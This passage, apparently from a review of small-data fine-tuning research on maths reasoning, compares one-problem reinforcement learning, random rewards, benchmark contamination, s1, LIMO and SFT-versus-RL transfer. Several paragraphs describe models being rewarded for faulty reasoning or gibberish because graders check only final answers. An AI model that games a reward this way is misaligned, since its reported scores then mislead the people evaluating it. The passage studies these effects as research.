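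The model eventually overfit. After about 1,400 steps on the wind problem, or 1.4 million attempts, its reasoning on that problem started to become incoherent. By step 1,860 it was writing pieces of the correct calculation mixed with scraps of several languages and program code. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not penalise the gibberish. The same version of the model still wrote readable solutions to test questions and scored 74.0% on MATH500, so its training rollouts were a poor guide to how well it solved other problems.

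### What the label contributed

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the loss and changed the label of the wind problem to find out which part of the training mattered. The table gives the best MATH500 score from each run. The policy gradient is the part of the loss that makes rollouts more or less likely according to their advantages.

| Loss | Label | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient alone | 12.8 | 71.8 |
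| Full loss | 12.8 | 74.8 |
| Full loss | 12.7 (correct) | 73.4 |
| Full loss | 4 (wrong but plausible) | 57.0 |
| Full loss | An absurdly large number | 64.4 |
| Entropy bonus alone | Not used | 63.4 |

The policy gradient alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Two other parts of the loss, a KL penalty and weight decay, made hardly any difference.

In the run with the absurd label, no rollout ever matched that number, so every reward was 0 and the policy gradient vanished. Only the entropy bonus was left to improve the model, and the score was about the same as with the bonus alone. The model thus gained more than 27 points without any information about the right answer. A correct or nearly correct label added about another 10 points.

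Training with the label 4 gave worse results than training with the absurd label because the model sometimes answered 4, earned a reward for a faulty calculation and learned to repeat it. A wrong label does more harm when the model can produce it than when no attempt will ever match it.

Wrong labels did less damage in a large training set. When Wang and colleagues gave random wrong labels to 60% of the 1,209 problems, the six-test average fell only from 35.9% to 34.6%. With 90% wrong labels it fell to 31.2%, below the 35.0% from training on the wind problem alone, even though about 120 labels were still correct.

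### How much of the gain was format?

In a further control, described in an appendix to the study, the grader gave a 1 whenever it found a final answer in the required box, right or wrong. With this reward, training on the wind problem raised MATH500 to 65.4% and the six-test average to 29.2%, which is 80% of the original gain on MATH500 and two thirds of that on the average. Rewarding format alone produces a similar share of the gain when training uses all 1,209 problems, so the same doubt applies to ordinary RFT of this model.

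"Format" is a slightly misleading word for what changed, because the starting model was not losing marks by putting right answers in the wrong place. When Wang and colleagues had another model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the right answer anywhere, boxed or not, the starting model scored 35.8%, almost exactly what the automatic grader gave it. Often it never reached an answer, because about 40% of its responses to MATH500 got stuck in repetition. Much of what it learned was apparently to finish its responses. This may also be why the entropy bonus helped on its own for the first 20 steps, since a little randomness can break a loop. With more steps, the output became random and the score fell to zero.

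Training with the correct label still scores 7.4 points higher on MATH500 and 5.8 points higher on the average than training with the format reward. This gain depends on the problem. When Wang and colleagues reduced the wind problem to its last step, finding the cube root of 2,048, the average reached only 30.0%. They think the full problem helped more because its several steps allow different lines of reasoning.

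Prompting alone can produce some of the improvement. With the wind problem and a model-written solution to it in the prompt, the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 75.4% on MATH500, compared with 51.0% without them and 79.2% after RFT on the problem. However, in a conference talk on the study, Wang reported that this approach failed with two other models, and that the circle problem worked poorly as an example in a prompt although it had worked well for training.

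In a LessWrong post, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning, including this one, and concluded that most had understated what the models could do before training. They cite other evaluations that put Qwen2.5-Math-7B at about 64% on MATH500. If that is the fair starting point, training on one problem raised the model's score by 15 points, not 28. A commenter reasonably objected that a better evaluation might raise the trained model's score too. Settling this would require testing the model before and after training under the same improved conditions.

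Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, came close to such a test. They found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better on MATH500 without the chat template, the fixed text that normally surrounds a request. Much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only raised the model to the score it could already reach without the template.

### Rewards at random

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, went further and removed the connection between reward and correctness. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training. The problems came from DeepScaleR, the same collection of about 40,000 that Wang and colleagues had used. The runs differed only in their reward, except for one that repeated the training on the wind problem.

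| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| The labelled answer, on the wind problem only | 26.0 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

When a coin toss decides the reward, correct and wrong rollouts get the same average advantage, zero, so the pushes on each token should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attribute the model's improvement to GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is 20% and a token had probability 0.02 when the model wrote it. Once the probability passes 0.024, rewarded rollouts stop pushing it up, but unrewarded ones still push it down. A token that started at 0.85 can't reach its upper limit, which would be 1.02. If it drops below 0.68, unrewarded rollouts stop pushing it down,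 but rewarded ones still push it up. Over many steps the model therefore does more of what it was already likely to do. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer reliably improved the model, and runs got better or worse by chance.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B happens to do better when it relies more on a method it already uses. It writes Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH500 and makes up the output, since it can't run the code. It gets 60.9% of these answers right, compared with 28.0% of those without code. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%.

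A prompt can have much the same effect. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 36.2% to 60.4% with no training. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama models and OLMo2-7B don't have the helpful habit, and random or wrong rewards generally left their scores flat or lowered them.

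These results make the one-problem study look much less impressive, because a single correct label produced a gain of 26.0 points and rewards assigned at random produced 21.4. The revised version of Shao and colleagues' paper warns more bluntly than the first that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect any real improvement in capability. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future studies include a run with a meaningless reward as a control.

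### Had the model seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected a simpler cause, that Qwen2.5 had memorised the test questions. They gave models the first part of each MATH500 problem and let them continue. Given the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question exactly, including its condition on 2²⁴, and then answered it correctly.

When given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of these incomplete questions correctly. It completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a test released in May 2025, after the model. This is strong evidence that MATH500 questions, probably with solutions, were in Qwen's training data.

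Wu and colleagues then generated random arithmetic expressions, which could not have been in any model's training data, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 with 5 operations and 700 with 10. Because exact matches with long decimals are rare, they replaced the usual right-or-wrong reward with one that rose as the answer got closer. With this reward, the model improved steadily and passed its best-of-16 score from before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded instead.

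They conclude from this that memory, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. The experiment shows that random rewards don't teach long arithmetic, but it doesn't prove that the gains on MATH500 came from recalled answers. Those gains could also have come from a habit such as writing code, which may help less with arithmetic than with competition problems.

In his talk, Wang accepted that contamination is real but denied that it overturns the one-problem result. His data partly support him. Minerva Math is a set of 272 university science problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one. On this test, the wind problem raised the smaller model's score from 8.1% to 29.8%, while the format reward raised it to 22.1%. The correct label therefore accounted for about 21 more correct answers, a modest gain that is unlikely to come from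 recall because the Qwen models had probably not memorised the test.

Work from 2026 has not settled the wider argument over whether memory explains these gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that meaningless rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen and colleagues (2026) offer a model of why such rewards can also help without contamination. Their training problems do not appear in the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's data.

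*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens, which contain no problem to remember. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the random tokens. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. It appears that the instruction alone can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. These results make an explanation specific to Qwen less likely.

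The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) lists three competing explanations: GRPO's limit on probability changes, contamination, and the strength of the starting model. It treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and settings. More than one explanation could well be true, because a model is already likely to produce both memorised answers and useful habits.

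### Other models, including one that already reasons

Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with several other starting models. The table gives the average score across the six tests for different numbers of training problems. The single-problem runs used the wind problem.

| Starting model | None | 1 | 4 | 16 | 1,209 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 22.4 | 40.2 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.8 |
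| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 2.0 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6 | 37.1 | – | – | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5 | 19.0 | 19.8 | – | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (reasoning) | 37.4 | 44.3 | 46.8 | 47.9 | 49.1 |

The large gains are all on base models. RFT on the wind problem alone raised the base model in the main experiment to 35.0%, about as high as its developers' own further training had. That training produced the instruction-tuned version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which scored 35.6% before RFT on the wind problem and improved little with it. Shao and colleagues also found that models that had already been through reinforcement learning barely improved, whatever the reward.

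For Llama, the table contains no good evidence that the label helped. Training on one problem raised its average by 1.5 points, while 10 steps with the entropy bonus alone raised it by 2.0. Training on the wind and circle problems together raised it by 3.5 points, but almost all the Llama runs began to deteriorate before step 200.

Shao and colleagues trained ten models on the wind problem and found that it often gave no improvement outside the Qwen family. They left out the entropy bonus, so this was not an exact replication, and the omission can matter a great deal. Their Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH500, while the one Wang and colleagues trained on the same problem scored 71.2% in the same evaluation. Wang and colleagues had also selected the wind problem using a Qwen model, so another problem might suit Llama or OLMo better.

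The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B are the most relevant to adapting a reasoning model, because it had already learned to write long chains of thought from worked solutions. Training on one problem raised its average score by 6.9 points, while 4 problems raised it by 9.4, 16 by 10.5 and 1,209 by 11.7. One problem gave about 60% of the full gain and 16 gave 90%, whereas for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B one problem gave 95%. With one problem, the DeepSeek model's scores began to fall after about 100 steps, but with 4 or 16 they kept improving for longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that such a model needs more examples to keep training stable.

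It is unclear how much of the 6.9 points came from better reasoning. Wang and colleagues report no format-reward control for this model, and they cut its answers off at 8,192 tokens in both training and testing. Under that limit, a model that writes long chains of thought can score higher just by finishing sooner, much as the base model gained by no longer repeating itself. This model is also built on Qwen, so it may have memorised some of the same test questions.

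Even if the whole gain is real, it was in mathematics, where the model could already solve a good share of the test problems. The study did not include programming or any professional field. Its results make it plausible that 16 answers can be enough to improve a skill a reasoning model already has, but they give little reason to expect the same in a field where the model lacks the facts.

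## How few worked solutions does supervised fine-tuning need?

How many examples SFT needs depends heavily on the task. Je and Raffel (2025), in *Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 30 specialised tasks in fields such as law, medicine and finance, using between 50 and 5,000 labelled examples per task. Accuracy on some tasks rose sharply with the first 50 examples, while on others it hardly changed until the training set reached a certain size. Performance tended to level off before 2,500 to 5,000 examples. SFT therefore needs thousands of examples only for some tasks. However, most of these tasks asked for a category or a short answer, so the labels contained no reasoning. The best-known evidence on worked solutions comes from mathematics, where two teams in early 2025 trained strong reasoning models on 1,000 solutions or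 fewer.

### s1: a thousand solutions by Gemini

For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions, mostly from maths competitions, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a chain of thought and an answer for each. Removing failed and badly formatted items left 51,581. They then dropped every question that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct could answer, which left 24,496. From these they selected 1,000. They took 384 from the sources they trusted most. For the rest, they repeatedly picked a subject at random and then a question within it, favouring questions with long Gemini solutions.

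The starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was already instruction-tuned. Training it for five passes over the 1,000 solutions took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The table compares the resulting model with models trained on other selections from the same pool. AIME, a competition for strong American school students, has 30 problems a year, and GPQA Diamond has 198 PhD-level science questions.

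| Training set | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| The selected 1,000 | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| All 59,029 | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

On AIME, the model solved 8 problems before fine-tuning, 15 after training on the selected set, and 11 after training on the random set. On MATH500, the random set gave almost three quarters of the selected set's gain, so selection mattered mainly for the hardest problems. Training on the whole pool took 394 GPU hours instead of the selected set's 7, and the model solved one more AIME problem. With only 30 problems, the 95% interval for that difference runs from −13 to +20 percentage points, so the full pool could still be considerably better.

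At test time, Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced the marker that ends the model's chain of thought with the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. This raised the AIME score to 56.7, but it involves no training, so the gain does not come from the 1,000 examples.

A week after the release, the team had DeepSeek-R1 write new solutions to the same 1,000 questions. The resulting model, s1.1, scored 56.7 on AIME 2024 without the "Wait" trick. On AIME 2025, changing the teacher nearly doubled the score, from 26.7 for the original s1 to 50.0, with no new problems. DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 49.6 on AIME 2025, but DeepSeek reports 72.6 for it on AIME 2024, well above s1.1.

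### LIMO: 817 solutions from mixed sources

*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used the same starting model and chose its problems even more strictly. It started with a pool of tens of millions and removed every problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct could solve in a few attempts. It then kept only problems on which DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models also had low success rates, and balanced these across subjects, leaving 817.

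They gathered official solutions and others written by human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. After discarding those with wrong answers, they selected for clear structure and frequent checking. They don't say how many of the 817 solutions came from each source. The trained model interrupts itself with "Wait" and rechecks its sums much as DeepSeek-R1 does, so models probably wrote a large share of the solutions.

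Training raised LIMO's score from 16.5 to 57.1 on AIME 2024 and from 79.4 to 94.8 on MATH500. The s1 team had measured the same starting model at 26.7 on AIME 2024. The LIMO team averaged 16 attempts per problem, while the s1 team used one. Evaluation differences like this make LIMO's gain look about 10 points larger than s1's, even if training helped both models equally.

Ye and colleagues also trained the starting model on larger data sets. Training on 100,000 solutions from the NuminaMath collection lowered its average score over ten tests from 49.9 to 32.3, while 114,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 58.3. LIMO averaged 72.8. They credit careful selection of its training data, but a simpler method achieved most of its AIME result. Training on 500 past AIME problems with DeepSeek-R1's solutions gave 51.5 on AIME 2024, about 16 points more than training on 500 easy problems. The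 harder problems came from the same competition as the test, so that similarity may explain some of the difference. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, an October 2026 survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, cites a later experiment in which the length of the solutions mattered more than the difficulty of the problems.

Choosing so few problems takes a lot of computation. Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Angles Don't Lie*, object that both teams had to run large models over their entire pools. The s1 team discarded about 53,000 Gemini solutions. Someone who starts with only 1,000 problems can't be this selective, so the random set in the s1 table is a better guide to the results to expect.

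Results reported for LIMO can be based on either of two data sets, because the project announced a new data set and model in July 2025 on its code page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025).

### Ten solutions

The survey notes that fewer than 1,000 examples are often sufficient and cites one experiment with 10. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, ran that experiment to show that such gains are mostly not new reasoning ability. They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step-by-step solutions by its own instruction-tuned version, going over them 20 times. They also damaged the solutions in various ways:

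| Content of the 10 examples | Average of five maths tests (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 |
| Correct solutions | 64.0 |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Solutions with the steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Solutions with garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Training on wrong answers did almost no harm, so the model can't have learned much mathematics from the examples. It apparently learned to write out its steps and finish with an answer, much as models from the same family did in the one-problem reinforcement learning study. When the examples gave only the answers, it learned to skip the reasoning.

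The result varied little with the choice of examples. Five random sets of 10 averaged 81.0 on MATH500, with a standard deviation of 0.6. However, Yang and colleagues chose the training problems for each test from the matching part of the Big-Math collection, so the figure of 10 seems to apply to each test separately. Larger sets, up to 2,500 examples from each part, did no better than 10.

The gain depended on the starting model. On a set of six tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 24.1 to 46.9, Llama-3.1-8B from 3.6 to 11.2, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 9.9 to 10.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that weaker models can't learn the format from so few examples. But DeepSeek-Math-7B's score didn't change on four of the six tests, so the training may have been too light to change its output. Its instruction-tuned version scored 37.8, so the base model had a lot of room to improve.

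DeepSeek-R1 was a worse teacher here than the small instruction-tuned Qwen model, contrary to what one would expect from s1.1. Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long solutions overwhelm a small model when it is trained on only a few of them. The s1 team trained a model more than four times as large on 100 times as many solutions.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used a single problem, the wind problem from the reinforcement learning study. Ten open models wrote 10 solutions each, and seven proprietary models, including o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each critiqued all 100. Removing faulty critiques and trimming the rest reduced the total from 700 to 600. The model learns to write a critique when given the problem and one of the solutions, but is tested on solving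 problems as usual. An earlier paper, *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), had introduced the method with 50,000 examples.

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the critiques raised its average over six maths tests from 27.3 to 42.2. A stricter evaluation puts the model's average before this training at 32.2, which would reduce the gain from 15 points to 10. SFT on 600 correct solutions to the wind problem, written by the same seven proprietary models, lowered the average to 22.9. Wang, Nie and colleagues think critiques work better because they show the model many approaches and errors. It may also help that the model isn't trained to reproduce one particular solution, so it can't just memorise it.

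RFT on the same problem had reached 40.2. The critique method's 2-point lead comes entirely from Minerva Math, where it scored 40.4 and RFT scored 27.9. On the other five tests, the critique method averaged 42.5 and RFT averaged 42.6. With the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, RFT was ahead by 1 point.

The two methods differ most in compute. Critique training passed 75% on MATH500 after about 5 GPU hours, while RFT needed over 120 to reach a similar level. The 5 hours exclude the compute used to generate the solutions and critiques with 17 models. The method also needs more labels than its name suggests, because the team used another 500 maths problems to choose which checkpoint to keep.

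### Why a small set can be enough

The 1,000 solutions in the s1 set contain 4.7 million tokens, about 4,700 per problem, and nearly all of these tokens are targets for SFT. Five passes over the set train the model on more than 20 million next-token predictions.

The end of each solution was especially important. When Muennighoff and colleagues cut the training texts off at 4,096 tokens, 74% of them lost their endings. The model was then trained on too few examples of how to stop and answer, so it scored 30.0 on AIME 2024 instead of 50.0, and its chains of thought were three times as long.

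The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. The full s1 pool had roughly 45 times as many tokens and did little better, while Yang and colleagues' 10 solutions must have contained only a tiny fraction as many. The starting models had probably already learned most of the necessary mathematics. Only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 set were correct, which would be a serious problem if the model were learning mathematics from them. Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size with weaker training in maths and code, on the LIMO set. It scored 10.0 on AIME 2024, less than the newer model had scored before this training.

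*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* analysed models' internal features and likewise found that SFT reuses reasoning abilities in the base model instead of creating new ones. But the fine-tuning that produced s1 did more than make the model's usual answers more reliable. Muennighoff and colleagues had the model attempt each question up to 64 times before fine-tuning, and its most common answers still did not match s1's performance. The extra gain presumably came from the habit of reasoning at length and checking.

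Small models may benefit less from supervised fine-tuning on a few worked solutions. According to Yu and colleagues, several studies found that weak models struggle to learn from long chains of thought. *LIMR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems worked as well as on the full set of 8,523, and that using such a selection can be particularly effective for smaller models with limited data.

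### Who wrote the reasoning

People wrote little of the reasoning in these experiments. The s1 pool included 182 probability questions from Stanford's PhD exams with handwritten solutions, but Gemini wrote new reasoning from the questions alone. Of these data sets, only LIMO drew on human solutions, and it mixed them with model-written ones.

Ye and colleagues tested how the quality of solutions affects training. They sorted human and model solutions to 500 problems into five levels by how well they explained and checked each step. Training on the best level raised the AIME 2024 score by about 15 points compared with training on the worst. Because they sorted by quality and not by author, the experiment doesn't show whether human solutions were worse. Yu and colleagues cite a study by Chandra and colleagues in which training on solutions paraphrased by a language model, even with errors,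 could work better than training on manually constructed ones. Perhaps a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

"A thousand examples" in this research therefore usually means a thousand problems plus a stronger model that can solve many of them. If no such model exists for a profession, experts have to write the solutions, and none of these experiments shows how many they would need to write.

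### Which results can be compared?

| Method | Examples used | Source of the reasoning | Starting model | Score before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, s1 | 1,000 solutions | Gemini Flash Thinking | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024: 26.7 → 50.0 |
| SFT, s1.1 | 1,000 solutions | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024: 26.7 → 56.7 |
| SFT, LIMO | 817 solutions | People and several models | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024: 16.5 → 57.1 |
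| SFT, ten examples | 10 solutions, apparently per test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Five maths tests: 37.8 → 64.0 |
| SFT, one problem | 600 solutions | Seven proprietary models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Six maths tests: 27.3 → 22.9 |
| Critique training, one problem | 600 critiques | Seven proprietary models | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Six maths tests: 27.3 → 42.2 |
| RFT, one problem | 1 final answer | The model itself | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | Six maths tests: 22.4 → 40.2 |

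The fairest comparisons are between s1 and s1.1, which differ only in the teacher, and between SFT and critique training on one problem, which share their starting model, teachers and tests. For critique training and RFT, the final scores are roughly comparable but the gains are not, because the two teams measured different scores for the untrained model. The same applies to LIMO and s1.1. Their final scores on AIME 2024 are almost equal, and on AIME 2025 s1.1 scored 50.0 and LIMO 44.6, a difference of fewer than two problems.

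The ten-example average includes easier tests, so it isn't comparable with the six-test averages. All the Qwen2.5-Math-7B experiments used MATH500, where the model scored 81.2 with ten solutions, 79.2 with one-problem RFT and 76.4 with critiques. Differences in evaluation could explain those gaps, and the model had probably memorised many of the questions. All the starting models in the table are base or instruction-tuned, and a reasoning model would probably gain much less from a few general maths solutions.

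## What is the evidence that reinforcement learning transfers better?

Many researchers now assume that RFT teaches a model skills that carry over to new situations, while SFT mostly makes it repeat its training data. Most of the evidence comes from three papers, which tested models on new questions from the same collection, on tasks with a changed rule, and on other subjects.

### The same questions with more solutions

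In *ReFT*, Luong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two base models, Galactica-6.7B and CodeLLAMA-7B, on three collections of maths problems with about 3,000, 7,400 and 15,000 training questions. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the worked solutions, one set in words and one as Python programs. For the SFT baseline, the team trained the models on these solutions for 40 epochs and kept the best checkpoint.

ReFT, short for reinforced fine-tuning, also starts with a warm-up of SFT on the worked solutions, usually for two passes. The model then attempts the same questions for 300 passes of reinforcement learning with PPO. A right answer gets a reward of 1, and in the datasets with numerical answers, a wrong number gets 0.1. When Luong and colleagues removed the KL penalty, accuracy fell to zero.

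They also tried rejection-sampling fine-tuning, adding up to 10 of the model's own correct solutions per question to the SFT data. The table gives average accuracy over the three test sets:

| Starting model | Form of the solutions | SFT | Rejection sampling | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica-6.7B | Words | 51.8 | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| Galactica-6.7B | Python | 64.5 | 66.7 | 71.2 |
| CodeLLAMA-7B | Words | 52.6 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
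| CodeLLAMA-7B | Python | 68.0 | 71.4 | 75.4 |

Rejection sampling achieved between a third and a half of ReFT's gain, so a good part of the gain came from training on several correct solutions per question. Sampling new solutions throughout training, but still discarding the wrong ones, did no better on average. The rest of ReFT's gain therefore probably came from using wrong attempts, perhaps helped by the KL penalty.

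ReFT helped least on multiple-choice questions, where a model can reach the right option by faulty reasoning. In one example, a model asked for the area of a rhombus with diagonals of 18 and 22 cm calculated 172, which was not an option, then chose the correct option, C (198). The grader rewarded the whole solution, including the faulty reasoning. With Galactica and solutions in words, ReFT and SFT both scored 58.1% on the multiple-choice questions. On a version of the questions without options, ReFT scored 45.2% and SFT 40.1%.

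This is good evidence that RFT can learn more from a set of questions, but it doesn't show that RFT can replace worked solutions, because every ReFT run started with a warm-up on them. The length of the warm-up made no clear difference to the final result. The test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, so the experiment measured generalisation only to new questions of the same kind.

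### A card game and a walk with changed rules

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained models on two tasks and then tested them with a changed rule. In their card game, the model must use the value of each of four cards once in a formula that equals 24. J, Q and K all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand contains at least one of them. The prompt states the rule each time.

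Suppose the cards are an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king. If the king counts as 10, then 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 = 24 is a solution. If it counts as 13, the model needs a different formula, such as (13 − 6 + 1) × 3 = 24. A model that has learned to treat every king as 10 will fail under the second rule, however good its arithmetic is.

In the navigation task, the model follows directions through real streets. At each point it can go forward, turn or stop. In training it turns by compass direction, such as "northeast", but in the test it must use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right". Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

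Chu and colleagues started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which is not a reasoning model. They first trained it with some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning with PPO. A program found the correct formulas for the card game, and the navigation data gave the correct action at every point on 1,000 training routes, all in New York. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) puts the full card-game data set at 800,000 examples.

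During RFT, a program checked each answer and told the model if it was wrong. The model could then try again, with up to five attempts at a hand of cards and two at a navigation step. The results below are for the changed rules:

| Test | Shared SFT checkpoint (%) | After more SFT (%) | After RFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
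| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The card-game figures are the share of hands solved within the allowed attempts. The navigation figures are the share of individual steps that were correct, a much easier standard than completing a route. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes.

RFT raised all four scores and SFT lowered all four. SFT's decline accounts for most of the gap between the two methods, ranging from 65% in the card game with images to 88% in text navigation. The results are mainly about how well each method retains existing ability, since the checkpoint both started from could already do some of the test. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) raises the same objection to many comparisons of the two methods.

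The fall to 1.3% in text navigation probably overstates how much the model lost. The sample routes in the paper all begin with a turn, and an episode ends after two wrong attempts. A model that merely kept using compass directions would fail at that first turn and never reach the straight stretches, which it should get right because "forward" and "stop" are valid under both rules.

RFT's gains in the card game were small, and the model still failed on 85% of hands. The gains also depended on retries. In separate runs with the same computing budget, RFT added 0.5 points when the model had one attempt per hand, 3.0 with five and 6.0 with ten. RFT may have partly taught the model to use the checker's feedback. The main SFT data contained no feedback, only a correct response to each prompt. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on data with errors and feedback, but performance under the new rule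 still fell.

The two methods used equal computation, but by the paper's formula for the card game, SFT could train on about three times as many tokens as RL because it didn't have to generate attempts. If SFT gradually weakens a model's ability to follow a new rule, those extra tokens would worsen its results.

The card-game prompts may also have contradicted themselves. The example test prompt in the appendix says that J, Q and K count as 11, 12 and 13, but its description of the output format still says 10. The mistake could be only in the figure, but if the real prompts contained it too, a model that used 10 was following one of its instructions.

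The most important limitation is that the SFT data contained no chains of thought. The target responses gave only the formula or the action, with a few fields of formatting. Lin and colleagues repeated the card game with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Under the 11-12-13 rule, the model solved 0% of hands after SFT on bare answers, 86% after SFT on chains of thought, and 76% after reinforcement learning.

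### New colours and new cities

Chu and colleagues also kept the rules fixed and changed the images. In the card task, they trained on black suits and tested on red ones. RFT raised the score from 23.6% to 41.2%, and SFT lowered it to 13.7%. For navigation, they tested the New York model on 18 routes in nine cities around the world. The number of routes it completed rose from 3 (16.7%) to 14 (77.8%) with RFT and fell to 2 (11.1%) with SFT.

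RFT's gains are much larger here than in the card game with a changed rule. They are also better evidence of transfer, because the model improved a great deal on images it had not trained on. The SFT result is harder to interpret, because SFT did badly in the card game with images even under the training rule. Chu and colleagues tried different learning rates and froze different parts of the model, but no run improved steadily beyond 30%. They found that RFT made the model better at recognising the cards while further SFT made it worse, and a model that misreads the cards will do badly under any rule.

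### Why SFT still came first

When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT and applied RFT directly to the text card game, every run failed. The model wrote such long, rambling responses that the checker couldn't extract a formula, so the model had no useful rewards to learn from. A short round of SFT taught it the required format. Chu and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict *DeepSeek-R1*, where reinforcement learning worked without prior SFT, because the starting model was different.

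Too much SFT was also a problem. In one navigation experiment, RFT started from a checkpoint that had gone through so much SFT that it got fewer than 1% of steps right under the new rule. RFT did not restore its performance, and the model kept applying the training rule. The paper's results therefore support a short round of SFT followed by RFT, but provide little evidence about RFT on its own.

A reasoning model usually follows a format reliably, so it may not need this first step. Starting from an overtrained checkpoint could still be a risk, since many reasoning models have been through a lot of SFT.

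### Training on maths, testing on everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, ran a comparison closer to how developers train reasoning models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method on 47,000 maths problems, going over the problems about one and a half times. For SFT, they had the larger Qwen3-32B write solutions and kept those with correct answers. They made one set with Qwen3-32B's thinking mode on, which produces long chains of thought, and one with it off. For RFT, they used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and only the final answers as labels.

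They tested the models on maths, on other reasoning (science, programming, planning and health-care exams), and on tasks that they classed as non-reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation or following formatting instructions. Each group had four tests. The averages below come from the individual scores, because two of the printed averages for other reasoning don't match them:

| Model | Maths | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
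|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, thinking on | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT, thinking off | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| RFT | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

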